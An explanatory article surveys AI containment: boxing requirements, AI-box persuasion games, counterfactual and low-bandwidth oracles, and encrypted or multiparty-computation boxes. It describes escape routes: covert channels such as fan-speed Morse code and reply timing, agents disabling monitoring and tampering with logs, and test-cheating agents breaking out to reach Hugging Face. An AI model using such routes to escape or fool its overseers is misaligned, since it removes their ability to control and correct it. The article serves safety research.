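# Heavyweight containment of superintelligent AI and why competing developers may not adopt it

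## What containment is and what makes a scheme heavy

*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) defines containment in two parts: preventing an artificial intelligence from affecting anything outside the environment its developers have authorised, and keeping what they observe of it trustworthy. Containment is also called boxing or confinement, and the hardware and software that enforce it are called the container. The closest equivalent in ordinary computer security is the isolated machine on which analysts run suspected malware to see what it does. AI containment is harder because it has to plan for a program that may be more intelligent than the people who built the container.

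Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI about as capable as people across most intellectual tasks. Definitions differ slightly. The glossary of Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) requires AGI to be capable of most cognitive work, including most of the economically valuable work that a person can do remotely, while *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as the measure. A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost all domains, a definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom cited in *AI as IA* (2025). *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, sets a higher bar, requiring a system more capable than large organisations of people.

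For containment, a system's particular abilities matter more than exactly where superintelligence begins. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017), a follow-up to the 2016 survey, matches abilities to escape routes. A system good at hacking and planning could get out through security flaws, one good at manipulation could influence its operators, and one with strong technological ability might find a channel nobody had thought of. A channel is any route, intended or not, by which information or influence passes between the AI and the outside. An AI far short of superintelligence can therefore already be hard to contain if its strongest ability is hacking.

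### Why people who rely on alignment still want a container

Alignment is a separate undertaking: giving the system goals and behaviour that are acceptable to the people responsible for it. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision Analysis*, show the separation in a fault tree, a kind of diagram that engineers use to trace how failures combine into an accident. Their catastrophe needs two things at once: a superintelligence gains a decisive advantage over humanity, and it then acts unsafely. "Containment fails" sits under the first of these, and the failure of human attempts to make the AI's goals safe sits under the second. Since both branches have to go wrong, either barrier would be enough if it held. (Barrett and Baum use "containment" broadly, for anything that keeps the AI from gaining that advantage, other AIs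 included. Their "confinement", meaning restrictions built into the AI's own hardware or software, is closer to what Babcock and his co-authors have in mind.)

The tree makes the two barriers look more independent than they are. Developers rely largely on testing to find out whether alignment has worked, and if the system they are testing turns out to be misaligned, they need containment during the test. Babcock and colleagues gave containment this role in 2017. They agreed with the sceptics that it is not a long-term solution, but wanted it as a tool for developing systems with sturdier properties, such as learning what people value or accepting correction from their developers. An AGI with both properties would not need a container, but experience with software suggests that developers are very unlikely to get there on the first try, so they need containment while they test early versions.

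Testing an AI system may itself be dangerous. The 2016 survey lists things that a wide range of goals, though not all, would give a system some reason to do during testing: pass the test even if it lacks the property in question, take control of the test environment, copy itself to other computers, and look for the security holes that would make all this possible. The survey describes the resulting circularity: "the tests that would reveal whether testing is safe are not necessarily safe themselves".

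Their illustration is an AGI that plays Super Mario Brothers and has no objective except a high score. A thorough player explores the game's bugs as well as its intended rules, and human players have already found bugs that let them run arbitrary code on the console. Such code can set the score to 2³¹ − 1, the largest number its four-byte field will hold. But suppose the test software copies scores into a wider number format before showing them to the AI, as one real testing platform does. The AI could then get a higher score by breaking out of the game and running code on the ordinary server that hosts the simulated console. By then it would have escaped a restricted environment twice and collected an enormous reward each time. From the server it might discover the internet and find other games of Mario with low scores.

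This is only a story, so it is weak evidence, but a similar real case occurred ten years later. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models undergoing cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026 got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI says one main cause was that the agents were trying to cheat on their assigned tasks by finding the solutions online. OpenAI was running the evaluations to learn what the models could do and which safeguards they would need.

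### Six requirements, and what an air gap leaves out

Developers should be able to understand an AI's operation as a series of function calls that take known inputs, always return the same output for the same computation, and have no other effects. Babcock and colleagues derive six requirements from this ideal, each of which prevents one kind of departure from it.

1. No unintended channels. Developers should know everything the system interacts with. Internet access is the obvious thing to remove, but the requirement also covers radio interference from the hardware, deleted files that are still readable on a disk, and anything that one test stores and a later test can read.
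2. Trustworthy logs. The system must have no direct control over log files or debugging information, so that a programmer who inspects its state sees the computation that actually ran.
3. Reliable checks. A container needs tripwires, automatic checks that halt the system when it does something it should not. The system must be unable to remove them, and should not be able to study them in detail either.
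4. Reproducibility. If developers add measuring instruments and rerun the system on the same inputs, they should get the same result. All randomness therefore has to come from an explicit seed, a starting number that they can set again.
5. Secure reset. After a test the hardware must return to a pristine state, which means that the system never gets the kind of access that would let it rewrite firmware, the low-level software inside the devices themselves.
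6. Isolation between tests. Experiments that run at the same time, or on the same machines, must have no way of signalling to one another.

All this must hold even if the system is significantly more intelligent than anyone expected, because the developers choose the containment scheme before they know how intelligent it will be.

Many people first suggest an air gap, which means that the computer system has no network connection to the outside. An air gap only partly meets the requirement about channels. Developers may create a connection to get around a technical problem, and a computer leaks radio signals that a program can shape by adjusting its computation. An air gap does very little to meet the other requirements. A system on a disconnected machine can still alter its own logs, disable a tripwire or hide something in firmware. If it falsifies the test meant to show whether it is safe,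 the developers may well connect it to the outside themselves, believing it is safe.

*AI Sandboxes* (2026) makes the same point more generally, arguing that isolation mechanisms can support a claim that a system is isolated, but that any other claim of assurance needs further evidence. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) reports that audits after recent escapes found agents that had switched off monitoring and tampered with logs to conceal what they had done. It proposes running the agent in one hardware-protected virtual machine and keeping the network rules, file rules and audit log in another, so that an agent that takes over its own machine completely still cannot reach them. This design addresses log tampering, which an air gap does not, but *Airlock* acknowledges that it does not guarantee closing every covert channel.

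### Light, medium and heavy

Babcock and colleagues sort containment mechanisms by how much they burden the people who use them. A mechanism is light if the burden is small, comparable to developing and using a software library. It is medium if it noticeably compromises the AI's performance or makes the AI noticeably harder to develop. It is heavy if it severely hinders the AI's performance, development or usefulness.

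An accessible off-switch is light containment because it costs almost nothing to install. Limiting an AI to answering a few multiple-choice questions is heavy containment. This restriction is meant to stop the AI from talking its operators into releasing it, and it works by removing most of the AI's usefulness. It also makes the system harder to study. The 2017 guidelines classify firewalls, ordinary software sandboxes and virtual machines as light. A virtual machine is software that runs one computer inside another and limits what the inner one can access.

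The virtual machine is the least settled of these cases because there are many ways to build one. The 2017 guidelines classify a slower variety, in which software intervenes at the level of single processor instructions, as medium. Abdollahi and colleagues tested a hardened, two-machine design on a development board. File performance and network delay for short messages worsened by less than 15%, while network bandwidth fell by half or more. They expect this to have little effect on typical agent tasks. The burden seems light for an agent that mostly exchanges short texts with a server, but someone whose agents move large datasets all day would notice the loss, which fits the guidelines' definition of medium.

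By definition, whether a mechanism is heavyweight therefore depends on the user's purpose as well as on the mechanism, because a measure can only hinder usefulness for a particular use. Multiple-choice output takes little away from a mathematician who wants a yes or no on one conjecture, but it would leave a company that sells a coding assistant with no product to sell. An air gap is tolerable for a team that keeps all its data in the building, but unworkable for one whose product has to browse the live web.

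A scheme's weight also depends on whether it works with the tools researchers want to use. In their 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues classify a mechanism with no significant computing overhead as medium while it is incompatible with the software researchers would otherwise find most productive. It becomes light once someone fixes the incompatibility, although the mechanism itself has hardly changed, so further engineering can remove some of the weight.

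The 2016 survey defines heavy containment by its cost, while the 2017 guidelines define it by its reliability, calling containment heavy if there is strong theoretical reason to believe that even a superintelligence could not get around it. The guidelines' examples are allowing only a small number of yes/no answers, shuffled before anyone reads them; running the AI under homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data without decrypting it; and putting the data centre somewhere very inaccessible. The last example fits the definition poorly, because remoteness doesn't prove anything about what a system can do to its logs. If "heavy" means costly, then "heavy schemes are expensive" is true by definition, but "the most reliable schemes are heavy" is a claim about existing proposals, and a cheap scheme with a sound proof behind it would refute it.

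### The argument from competition

The safety tax is the usual name for the burden, financial or otherwise, that a safety measure places on its user. LessWrong's glossary entry *Alignment Tax* counts extra developer time, extra computing and lost performance. The case against expecting anyone to use heavy containment in a competitive field rests on this tax.

1. The strongest containment schemes carry a high safety tax.
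2. A team that competes with other teams loses ground by paying it.
3. Competing teams will therefore not adopt these schemes unless something changes the payoffs.
4. Lighter mechanisms, which such teams might accept, may still reduce the risk.

Babcock and colleagues give examples to support the claim that heavyweight containment is very burdensome, and their thesis is that lighter mechanisms are valuable. They make the two claims about competition in a single sentence of the introduction, without arguing for them, when they write that the proposed measures "seem too burdensome to be implemented by competitive AGI projects". The paper doesn't explain what makes a project competitive, how much burden is too much, or what a rival gains when a careful team slows down.

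"Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment" (2017) argues that in a competitive scenario, heavy measures "would cause anyone applying them to fall behind", and cites a model of an AI race by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. It also suggests that responsible researchers have a good chance of accepting measures that keep costs within the same order of magnitude. A measure that tripled a project's computing bill would meet that standard, but a team a few weeks ahead of its nearest rival might not accept it.

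Formal work on the question tends to start from a trade-off between safety and performance. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, the blogger quevivasbien describes a model, built with Robert Trager and Nicholas Emery-Xu, in which each competitor divides its spending between the two. Safety determines the probability of a disaster, and performance determines how the competitor fares against the others. The model defines the safety tax precisely enough to use in calculations, but it doesn't show that the tax exists, because it assumes that money spent on safety is unavailable for performance.

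Even if heavy containment makes a team lose ground, that alone doesn't show the team will not adopt it. The team might accept the delay if it feared an accident more than it feared its rivals, or if it was far enough ahead. It might need the heavy container only for a few weeks of testing and could then go back to something lighter. If every competitor had to accept the same delay, none would lose its place.

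Lighter mechanisms are unlikely to fill the gap that the others leave. The 2016 paper judged light containment unlikely to suffice for an AGI with demonstrated ability to improve itself, and the 2017 paper said the same of a superintelligent one. The hope was that light containment would offer protection at an earlier stage, above all for groups that have no AGI yet and need to make sure that one they build by surprise does not escape before they notice.

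## Limiting the system to a few bits of answer

Somebody always has the authority to open a container, and a system that can hold a conversation can try to persuade that person to open it. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) discuss oracles, AIs that only answer questions. They point out that even if an oracle's box works perfectly, the oracle still affects the world through its answers. It could feign benevolence, offer a bribe, threaten blackmail, or give advice whose side effects eventually lead to its release. Several researchers have tried to make oracles safe by shortening the answers, and some by changing what the system gains from answering.

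### Can a conversation open the box?

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of superintelligence, was arguing with people who could not imagine anything an AI might say that would make them release it. He offered to play the AI in a private chat, with one of them as the gatekeeper. The gatekeeper had to keep talking for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper did not release the AI, Yudkowsky would pay $10 in the first game, in March, and $20 in the second, in July. He won both games and has refused to explain how.

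The rules he wrote down after the second game restrict both sides. The AI player may not offer real money or make real threats, and wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily lets the AI out. Tricks don't count, even ones that would free a real AI, such as getting the gatekeeper to accept the blueprint of a dangerous machine. The gatekeeper may not consult friends, and can't stall by asking for a week to think, because the AI player can announce that the week has passed. Neither player may reveal more than the outcome unless both agree.

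Reports from later players are mixed. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* describes two wins by Tuxedage, the first as gatekeeper and the second as the AI, so only the second was an escape. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, a player describes giving in during a similar game. In *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating*, the AI player lost and the gatekeeper found the game uninteresting. One commenter there planned to play gatekeeper by meeting every offer with the same refusal and being bored for two hours. With a real AI, the commenter would sleep on the decision and ask other people, which the game's rules forbid.

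A handful of games with mostly unpublished transcripts is too little evidence to estimate how often a gatekeeper would give in. The players weren't a random sample, since Yudkowsky accepted only people who advocated boxing and said they couldn't imagine being persuaded. He calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". If the reports are honest, they refute the claim that a determined person can always say no. They show very little about how a committee with a written procedure would respond, and because of the secrecy nobody can check whether the winning arguments would work with real stakes. However, a human played the AI, and a superintelligence would presumably be better at persuading the gatekeeper.

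Ordinary persuasion has been studied more systematically. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, describes in his newsletter an experiment in which people answered trivia questions and forecast near-future events while persuaders argued for assigned answers, some true and some false. The researchers paid quiz takers for accuracy and human persuaders for success. Language models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, still persuaded people more effectively than the human persuaders did. Changing a quiz answer is very different from releasing a contained AI, but the result makes it harder to dismiss conversation as a means of escape.

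### Yampolskiy's safe questions

The obvious remedy is to stop conversing with the AI, as in the confinement protocol Yampolskiy (2011) proposed in *Leakproofing the singularity*. Five years later, he co-wrote the survey expressing doubt that competitive projects would adopt such measures. Under the protocol, only simple programs supervise the AI, maintain it and pass messages to it, and none of them can release it. People may ask it only "safe questions", and a group of experts can review each one beforehand. A person must be able to find the answer to a safe question without the AI's help, and the possible answers must look equally likely in advance. The reply should fit into very few bits, ideally one.

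His example is a scientist with two equally promising candidate cures for cancer, each of which takes three years to develop and test. One bit from the AI indicates which to try first. A scientist who guesses will pick the wrong one half the time and lose three years, so a reliable answer saves a year and a half on average. The scientist would have found the cure without the AI, so the answer affects only when it is found.

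The saving grows quickly with the number of candidates. Suppose there are sixteen, exactly one works, and the laboratory can test only one at a time. Without help, the search takes eight and a half trials on average, or about 25 years. Four bits of reliable advice are enough to identify the working candidate, which cuts the search to a single three-year trial.

Questions that qualify are hard to find. Real candidates are rarely equally promising, and people most want a superintelligence to answer the questions they cannot answer themselves. Yampolskiy presents the protocol only as a possible way to delay harm while people benefit from the system. In a later essay, *The AI containment problem*, he considers secure long-term confinement unlikely and hopes to gain researchers a little more time.

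### Oracles that gain nothing from manipulation

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, considered oracles more generally, reviewed methods of controlling them, and concluded that even oracles present considerable challenges. A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, lists some human weaknesses that remain, including falling into traps, responding to social engineering and coming to depend on the oracle. It still rates oracles as strictly safer than general AIs. That seems right for any given system, because restricting it to answering questions can only reduce its options, but an oracle may not be safer if the team using it drops other precautions because of that restriction.

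Armstrong and O'Rourke made the idea precise under worst-case assumptions. Their oracle may be arbitrarily intelligent, at least one of its possible outputs would lead to its escape, and escaping would bring it the highest possible reward. An ordinary oracle would choose to escape under these conditions. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose two designs that should not, the first of which is the counterfactual oracle.

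1. People ask about some quantity F that they can measure later, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle produces an answer, o. With a small probability, a random event then erases the answer, and nobody ever reads it.
3. After an erasure, an automatic system waits until the true value of F is known and rewards the oracle according to how close o came.
4. If there is no erasure, the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

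The reward is R = I × S(F, o), where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, a formula whose expected value is highest when the forecaster reports its true expectation. A common choice is −(F − o)², the negative squared error. Because the oracle can earn a reward only when I is 1, its best answer is the expected value of F given an erasure. After an erasure, nobody has read o, so it cannot influence F, and a manipulative answer earns no extra reward. When people do read the answer, the oracle has already shut down with a reward of 0, which an escape would not change.

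Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw a forecast, the first company earned 25, the second 24, and so on down to zero. Publishing a forecast changed the profit to 70% of that figure plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero on erased forecasts but not on published ones, because publishing a forecast that would otherwise have been exactly right raised the profit by 30%. For example, a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 if a forecast of 6 was published. The experiment illustrates the reward rule but does not test safety under pressure, since so small a network could not have manipulated anybody.

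People sometimes need a forecast of a world in which nobody reads the forecast. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that defeat themselves. For example, a factory owner wants to know where a fire will start if nobody heeds the warning. The same paper proposes a variant in which answers are erased only in the planning world, the model from which the system computes its answer, so users need not lose any real answers.

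In the original design, the oracle learns only from erasures. If 1% of answers are erased, a team must ask 10,000 questions to get 100 graded answers. The team must also be able to grade them, so asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tries the treatment after an erasure. It can't put the question to a second oracle instead, because the first might anticipate this and forecast a world in which people have read the second one's answer. Above all, the automatic scorer must resist manipulation, which the cheating behind the Hugging Face break-in suggests is difficult.

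The counterfactual oracle may write answers of any length because its safety comes from its incentives. If training produces a system that pursues something other than the specified reward, the mathematical argument for its safety does not apply, and there is no length limit as a backup.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, does have such a limit. The team draws up a list L of permitted answers and leaves out anything that might lead to an escape. Alternatively it estimates the length of the shortest dangerous message and permits only shorter ones. If L is a list of companies and the question is which share will do best next week, the reward could be

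R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

where |L| is the number of companies and r(o) is the rank that the chosen company actually reaches. The best performer earns the oracle 1 and the worst earns it 0, while second place out of five earns 0.75.

The reward must also be episodic, meaning that the oracle maximizes only the reward for its next answer. Otherwise it might give a series of answers that are individually harmless but dangerous together. Since people read every answer, the oracle can also bring about what it predicts, as when a share tip leads people to buy the share. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions where knowing the answer doesn't change which answer is best. Some valuable questions, such as which research project to fund, have no obvious way to grade the answer. For these they suggest funding both the oracle's choice and a randomly selected project, then rewarding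 the oracle for the difference between their results. Each recommendation therefore requires funding two projects.

### What fits into twenty bits

One bit can select one of two possibilities. The answers to k questions with n options each can carry at most k × log₂(n) bits. Ten questions with four options each can therefore carry up to 20 bits, which allows 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, different patterns of answers. The table below shows how much a session of that size can convey, assuming that compression reduces text and program code to roughly one bit per character.

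| Task | Bits of output | Sessions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the best of 16 human-made designs | 4 | less than one |
| Find the faulty line in a 1,000-line program | about 10 | about half |
| Give 20 yes-or-no forecasts | 20 | 1 |
| Write a memo of 3,000 characters | about 3,000 | 150 |
| Write a program of 40,000 characters | about 40,000 | 2,000 |

A restricted system can only help people choose among possibilities they have already written down. It can review software but not write it. It could rank a laboratory's hypotheses, but coming up with a new one and explaining it would take far more than twenty bits. It cannot act as an agent, because an agent takes one step after another on its own and every command it issues counts as output.

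These figures count only the official answers. If the system can also refuse to reply, each question has five options and the session carries 23 bits. If it can choose in which of sixteen one-second slots each reply appears, the timing adds four bits a question, or 40 bits a session, which is twice as many as the official answers carry. Yampolskiy gives the example of an AI that sends Morse code by controlling its processor's cooling fan. Developers who restrict the answers must therefore still build the rest of the container, including a mechanism that releases every reply at a fixed time.

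### Short answers and serious harm

The number of bits in an answer measures only its length. "Is this missile warning genuine?" takes one bit, and so does "Is it safe to connect this system to the internet?" A false yes to the second would end the containment. How much damage an answer can do depends on the options people have listed and what they have agreed to do about each. Listing the options and agreeing on the responses is the most useful part of Yampolskiy's protocol. If people ask which of two cures to try first and would have been content to start with either, a malicious answer can only leave them with the slower of two acceptable outcomes.

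That protection weakens as the system answers more questions. One wrong answer is no worse than an unlucky guess, but a long series of them is much worse than the luck a person would expect from guessing. Someone who guesses at ten two-way choices will get all ten wrong about once in a thousand attempts, while a hostile system that knows the right answers can get all ten wrong every time.

Several short answers can also combine into a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine a team that trusts messages of up to 5 bits but has a question with 1,024 possible answers, which requires 10 bits. The team might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. This is safe if the team can check and reward the first half before starting the second oracle. If the team can check only the complete answer, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message. They conclude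 that the best questions break down into small parts that people can verify one at a time, each before moving on to the next.

Users may defeat the limit themselves, because anyone who wants a program from a yes-or-no oracle can ask whether its first bit is 1, then its second, and so on. Yampolskiy's expert reviewers should refuse such questions, but they work for a team that wants the program. The 2,000 sessions for a 40,000-character program take about five and a half years at one session a day, but 33 minutes if a script completes one every second. A sensible rule would therefore cap the bits per month as well as per answer. None of these proposals establishes how many bits are safe, and the 5 bits in the example are only an illustration.

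### Chalmers's objection

Yampolskiy was responding to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had described a "leakproof singularity" in which increasingly intelligent systems develop inside a simulated world that nothing can escape. People study the systems before deciding whether to let them out. Chalmers concluded that a completely leakproof arrangement is impossible, or at least pointless. A system is useful or interesting only if it affects people, who must at a minimum observe it, and observing it lets information out.

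He argues that information must not leak in either. A far more intelligent system that has read human texts could model its observers' psychology and behave in whatever way would lead them to open the box, even without addressing them directly. Language models learn from enormous quantities of human writing, so they fail this condition before anyone builds the container. The condition also conflicts with an advantage that Armstrong and O'Rourke claim for the low-bandwidth oracle. They say a sufficiently intelligent one could work out what its users want without being told, but it would have to know a great deal about them to do that.

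The objection refutes any promise of zero leakage, but it does not show that twenty bits, chosen from options that people wrote, are as dangerous as two hours of conversation. Chalmers thought the ideal worth approximating for early systems, which he expected to be easier to hold. In *The Singularity*, his later reply to commentators, he wrote that the greatest danger of leakage comes from observed simulations. He imagined superintelligent beings who leave millions of simulated universes running unobserved and gather statistics at the end. Those statistics are a narrow output channel, so he seems to accept that a little observation can be much safer than a lot. However, his simulators are superintelligent and may devise precautions that a human team could not.

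A hospital or a public laboratory might gladly accept this restriction when a short answer replaces years of work and people can check the result, as with the sixteen candidate cures. But a developer would compare those few bits with everything the same model could produce without the restriction.

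## Running the system under encryption

Limiting the AI to short answers leaves other channels open through the computer it runs on, which gives off heat and radio signals and may have security flaws in its software. Paul Christiano's *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010) proposed closing all these channels at once by running the AI under fully homomorphic encryption.

People normally want this kind of encryption for privacy. A hospital could send encrypted records to a cloud company, have the company's computers analyse them, and decrypt the results itself, so the company would never see a patient's name. Christiano instead proposed encrypting a program to protect the world from it.

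### How the box works

Christiano imagines a team that has the design of a powerful self-improving AI, which he calls Hal, but no good reason to think Hal is safe. The team wants Hal to design a safe successor.

1. The team creates two keys. Anyone can encrypt with the public key, but only the private key decrypts, and the team keeps it well away from the computer that will run Hal.
2. The team encrypts Hal's code, along with whatever it wants Hal to study, and loads the result onto the computer.
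3. The computer runs the encrypted code. Hal's intermediate results and its output all stay encrypted.
4. After some time the team destroys Hal and keeps the encrypted output.
5. A checking program, which also works on encrypted data, tests whether the output is the code of a "certifiably friendly" AI, one whose safe behaviour an automatic procedure can verify. The team decrypts one bit, the yes or no from this test.
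6. If the answer is no, the team decrypts nothing else. If it is yes, the computer runs the new AI, still under encryption, and the team decrypts only what that AI outputs.

The argument for safety is a proof by contradiction. Encryption is secure if nobody without the private key can tell an encryption of one message from an encryption of another. If Hal could make the computer behave unusually, an observer could tell an encrypted Hal from an encrypted harmless program of the same length, which would break the encryption. So if the encryption is secure, running Hal has "no computationally detectable effect on the rest of the world".

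The computer performs the same fixed series of additions and multiplications on random-looking numbers, whatever Hal is thinking. Hal couldn't send Morse code through the cooling fan, as the AI in Yampolskiy's example does, because its decisions would not change the processor's workload. It also couldn't exploit a security flaw in the host's software, because it can't choose the numbers that appear in memory.

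The private key is the weak spot, because any computer that uses it may leak part of it as radiation. Christiano thought a sufficiently powerful AI might recover the key from enough sensor data. He suggested doing the computations that use the key on a quantum computer or, for the "fantastically paranoid", shredding the key. Revealing the final message would then require another cryptographic tool.

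Encryption also makes the system harder to observe. Nobody can inspect Hal's logs or reasoning without decrypting them, and anything the team decrypts and reads is again a channel through which Hal could influence the outside world.

### Arithmetic on hidden numbers

A toy scheme shows how a computer can work on numbers that nobody can read. The secret key is an odd number p. To encrypt a bit m, which is 0 or 1, the owner picks a random whole number q and a small random number r, and computes

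c = pq + 2r + m

To decrypt, the owner divides c by p and checks whether the remainder is even (m = 0) or odd (m = 1). In symbols, m = (c mod p) mod 2. The remainder, 2r + m, is the noise that hides the bit from anyone who doesn't know p.

If p is 1001, the bit 1 becomes 7,012 with q = 7 and r = 2, and another 1 becomes 5,012 with q = 5 and r = 3. A computer without the key can now calculate with both numbers.

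| Step | Number the computer holds | Remainder (noise) | Decrypts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| First encrypted 1 | 7,012 | 5 | 1 |
| Second encrypted 1 | 5,012 | 7 | 1 |
| Add them | 12,024 | 12 | 0 |
| Multiply them | 35,144,144 | 35 | 1 |
| Multiply the product by itself | about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 224 | 0 (wrong) |

Adding the encrypted numbers gives the "exclusive or" of the hidden bits, which is 1 when exactly one bit is 1. Multiplying gives their "and", which is 1 when both bits are 1. With the constant 1, these two operations can build any program.

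The last row shows the difficulty. The noise should be 35 × 35 = 1,225, but that is larger than p, so the division removes another 1001 and leaves 224, an even number. Multiplication roughly doubles the number of digits in the noise, and ten successive layers of it multiply the number of digits by about a thousand. A larger p postpones the failure, but every number then gets longer and every operation slower. (A real scheme needs enormous numbers anyway, since anyone could guess 1001.)

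The remedy, known as bootstrapping, is to refresh a number before it gets too noisy. The owner publishes the secret key in encrypted form. The computer then uses the encrypted key to run the decryption procedure on the noisy number, which produces a new encryption of the same bit. The new noise depends only on the length of the decryption procedure. Bootstrapping takes a lot of computation because decryption has many operations, and the computer has to do all of them on encrypted numbers. It also requires the extra assumption that publishing a key encrypted under itself is safe.

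In *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, Kanpak and Unat (2026) timed a refresh on an H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. It took 368 milliseconds, about a thousand times as long as an encrypted multiplication. Their scheme allows 13 multiplications in a row between refreshes.

### The slowdown on real language models

*FHE Can't Save Us*, first posted on LessWrong in 2024, estimates that homomorphic encryption requires 1,000 to 1,000,000 times as much computation as ordinary computing. The estimate is a non-specialist's, and its supporting figures are inconsistent. The post says that multiplying two encrypted 32-bit integers takes about nine seconds instead of nanoseconds, a factor of billions, and gives a formula in which the computation required doubles with every additional layer, even with refreshing. Refreshing is meant to prevent such growth, and in Kanpak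 and Unat's system the number of refreshes grows only in proportion to the number of layers in the model.

The range itself is better supported. Kanpak and Unat kept the whole process of generating text encrypted, including the choice of each token (a word or part of a word). On one H100, GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, took 77 minutes to process a short prompt and then 544 seconds to produce each token. For Llama-3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2024, they project at least 1,569 seconds per token.

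In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-3-8B once over 128 tokens of input in 366 seconds on one H100. The user then decrypts the result and chooses the next token. Without encryption, an H100 takes very roughly a hundredth of a second to read the input or generate a token. Encryption therefore makes reading around 40,000 times slower and generating at least 150,000 times slower, which is well inside the LessWrong range and towards its upper end.

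Both systems encrypt the user's text but leave the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, readable on the server. This works for protecting the user's privacy, but anyone who copied the weights could run the AI outside the box. Christiano's scheme encrypts the program too. With Fan and colleagues' settings, a fully refreshed encrypted block takes up about 36 megabytes and holds at most 32,768 numbers, so eight billion encrypted weights could fill some 9 terabytes instead of 16 gigabytes. Multiplying two encrypted numbers also takes more computation than multiplying an encrypted number by a readable one. A boxed AI would therefore probably be slowed down more than the measurements from these systems suggest.

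When Kanpak and Unat spread a small model over two to four chips, each token took only about 9 to 13% less time, because much of the work has to happen in sequence. They expect larger models to benefit more. Researchers mostly use graphics chips because, as *TurboFHE* (2026) notes, these need no custom manufacturing. *FHE Can't Save Us* says that specialised chips might eventually reduce the overhead to between 10 and 100 times, but only if there are also several breakthroughs in algorithms. It argues that encryption inherently increases both data and operations by a factor of 100 to 1,000, which no chip can remove.

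### Training and testing

All these measurements are for inference, or running a finished model. *FHE Can't Save Us* proposes a box in which the team also encrypts training and testing, and decrypts the model only if it passes the tests. Training is far more demanding than inference because it runs the model over trillions of tokens, calculates how each weight should change, and has to finish one update before starting the next. At Fan and colleagues' speed, just reading a trillion tokens would take one H100 about 90,000 years.

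The table shows how long a three-month training run would take on the same number of chips.

| Slowdown | Length of the run |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 months |
| 10 times | 2.5 years |
| 100 times | 25 years |
| 1,000 times | 250 years |
| 40,000 times | 10,000 years |

A developer could instead train the model normally and encrypt only the tests. Ten thousand multiple-choice questions, each with a 128-token prompt and a one-token answer, would take about 42 days on one H100 at Fan and colleagues' speed, or ten hours on a hundred of them. A determined laboratory could do that for a small model with readable weights. But it could not run long tests in which an agent writes and executes code for hours, and the model would already have been trained without encryption.

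### Splitting the key, and the work

Whoever holds the private key decides whether the system gets out, which concentrates power in one organisation. *FHE Can't Save Us* therefore describes splitting the key into n pieces, any m of which are enough to decrypt. If seven institutions each held a piece and decryption required five pieces, any three institutions could block a release.

Splitting the key adds little computation by itself, since people need the key only at the end. Secure multiparty computation, in which several parties carry out a calculation jointly without seeing one another's inputs, adds far more. The post's estimate is that it would multiply the computation by 100 or more, on top of the increase from encryption. At a factor of 100, the 250-year training run would take 25,000 years.

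*A Solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, a LessWrong post from July 2026, uses multiparty computation to replace homomorphic encryption altogether. It divides every number among three computers. Suppose the secret is 5. Its owner draws a random straight line that has height 5 at position 0, such as 5 + 3x, and gives one computer the height at position 1, which is 8. The others get the heights at positions 2 and 3, which are 11 and 14. Any two points determine the line and reveal the 5, but one point doesn't. (A real scheme uses arithmetic that wraps around within a finite set of numbers, so that a single point reveals nothing whatsoever.)

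A second secret, 2, can be shared along the line 2 + 4x, which gives 6, 10 and 14. If each computer adds its two numbers, the results are 14, 21 and 28, which lie on a line with height 7 at position 0, the correct sum. If each multiplies them, the results are 48, 110 and 196, which lie on a curve with height 10 at position 0, the correct product. However, determining such a curve takes all three points, and another multiplication would require more points than there are computers. The computers therefore have to exchange messages after each layer of multiplications to turn the curve back into a straight line.

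Unlike homomorphic encryption, this method does not depend on the unproven assumption that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve. Most homomorphic schemes use problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that an AI model, with occasional human guidance, took about 60 hours to find a better attack on HAWK, a lattice-based scheme for digital signatures. Expert reviewers had not found the attack in two years. For the smallest keys, it cut the expected work by a factor of about 67 million, from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸. Leiden University (2026), whose researchers helped to develop HAWK, also reported the finding.

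Anthropic says that the attack doesn't affect lattice cryptography in general, so it doesn't directly threaten homomorphic encryption. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at this work, unless AIs undermine all the hard problems that cryptographers rely on. A box for a superintelligence has to allow for that possibility, because if the problem its encryption relies on turned out to be easy, anyone with a copy of the encrypted program could decrypt and run it.

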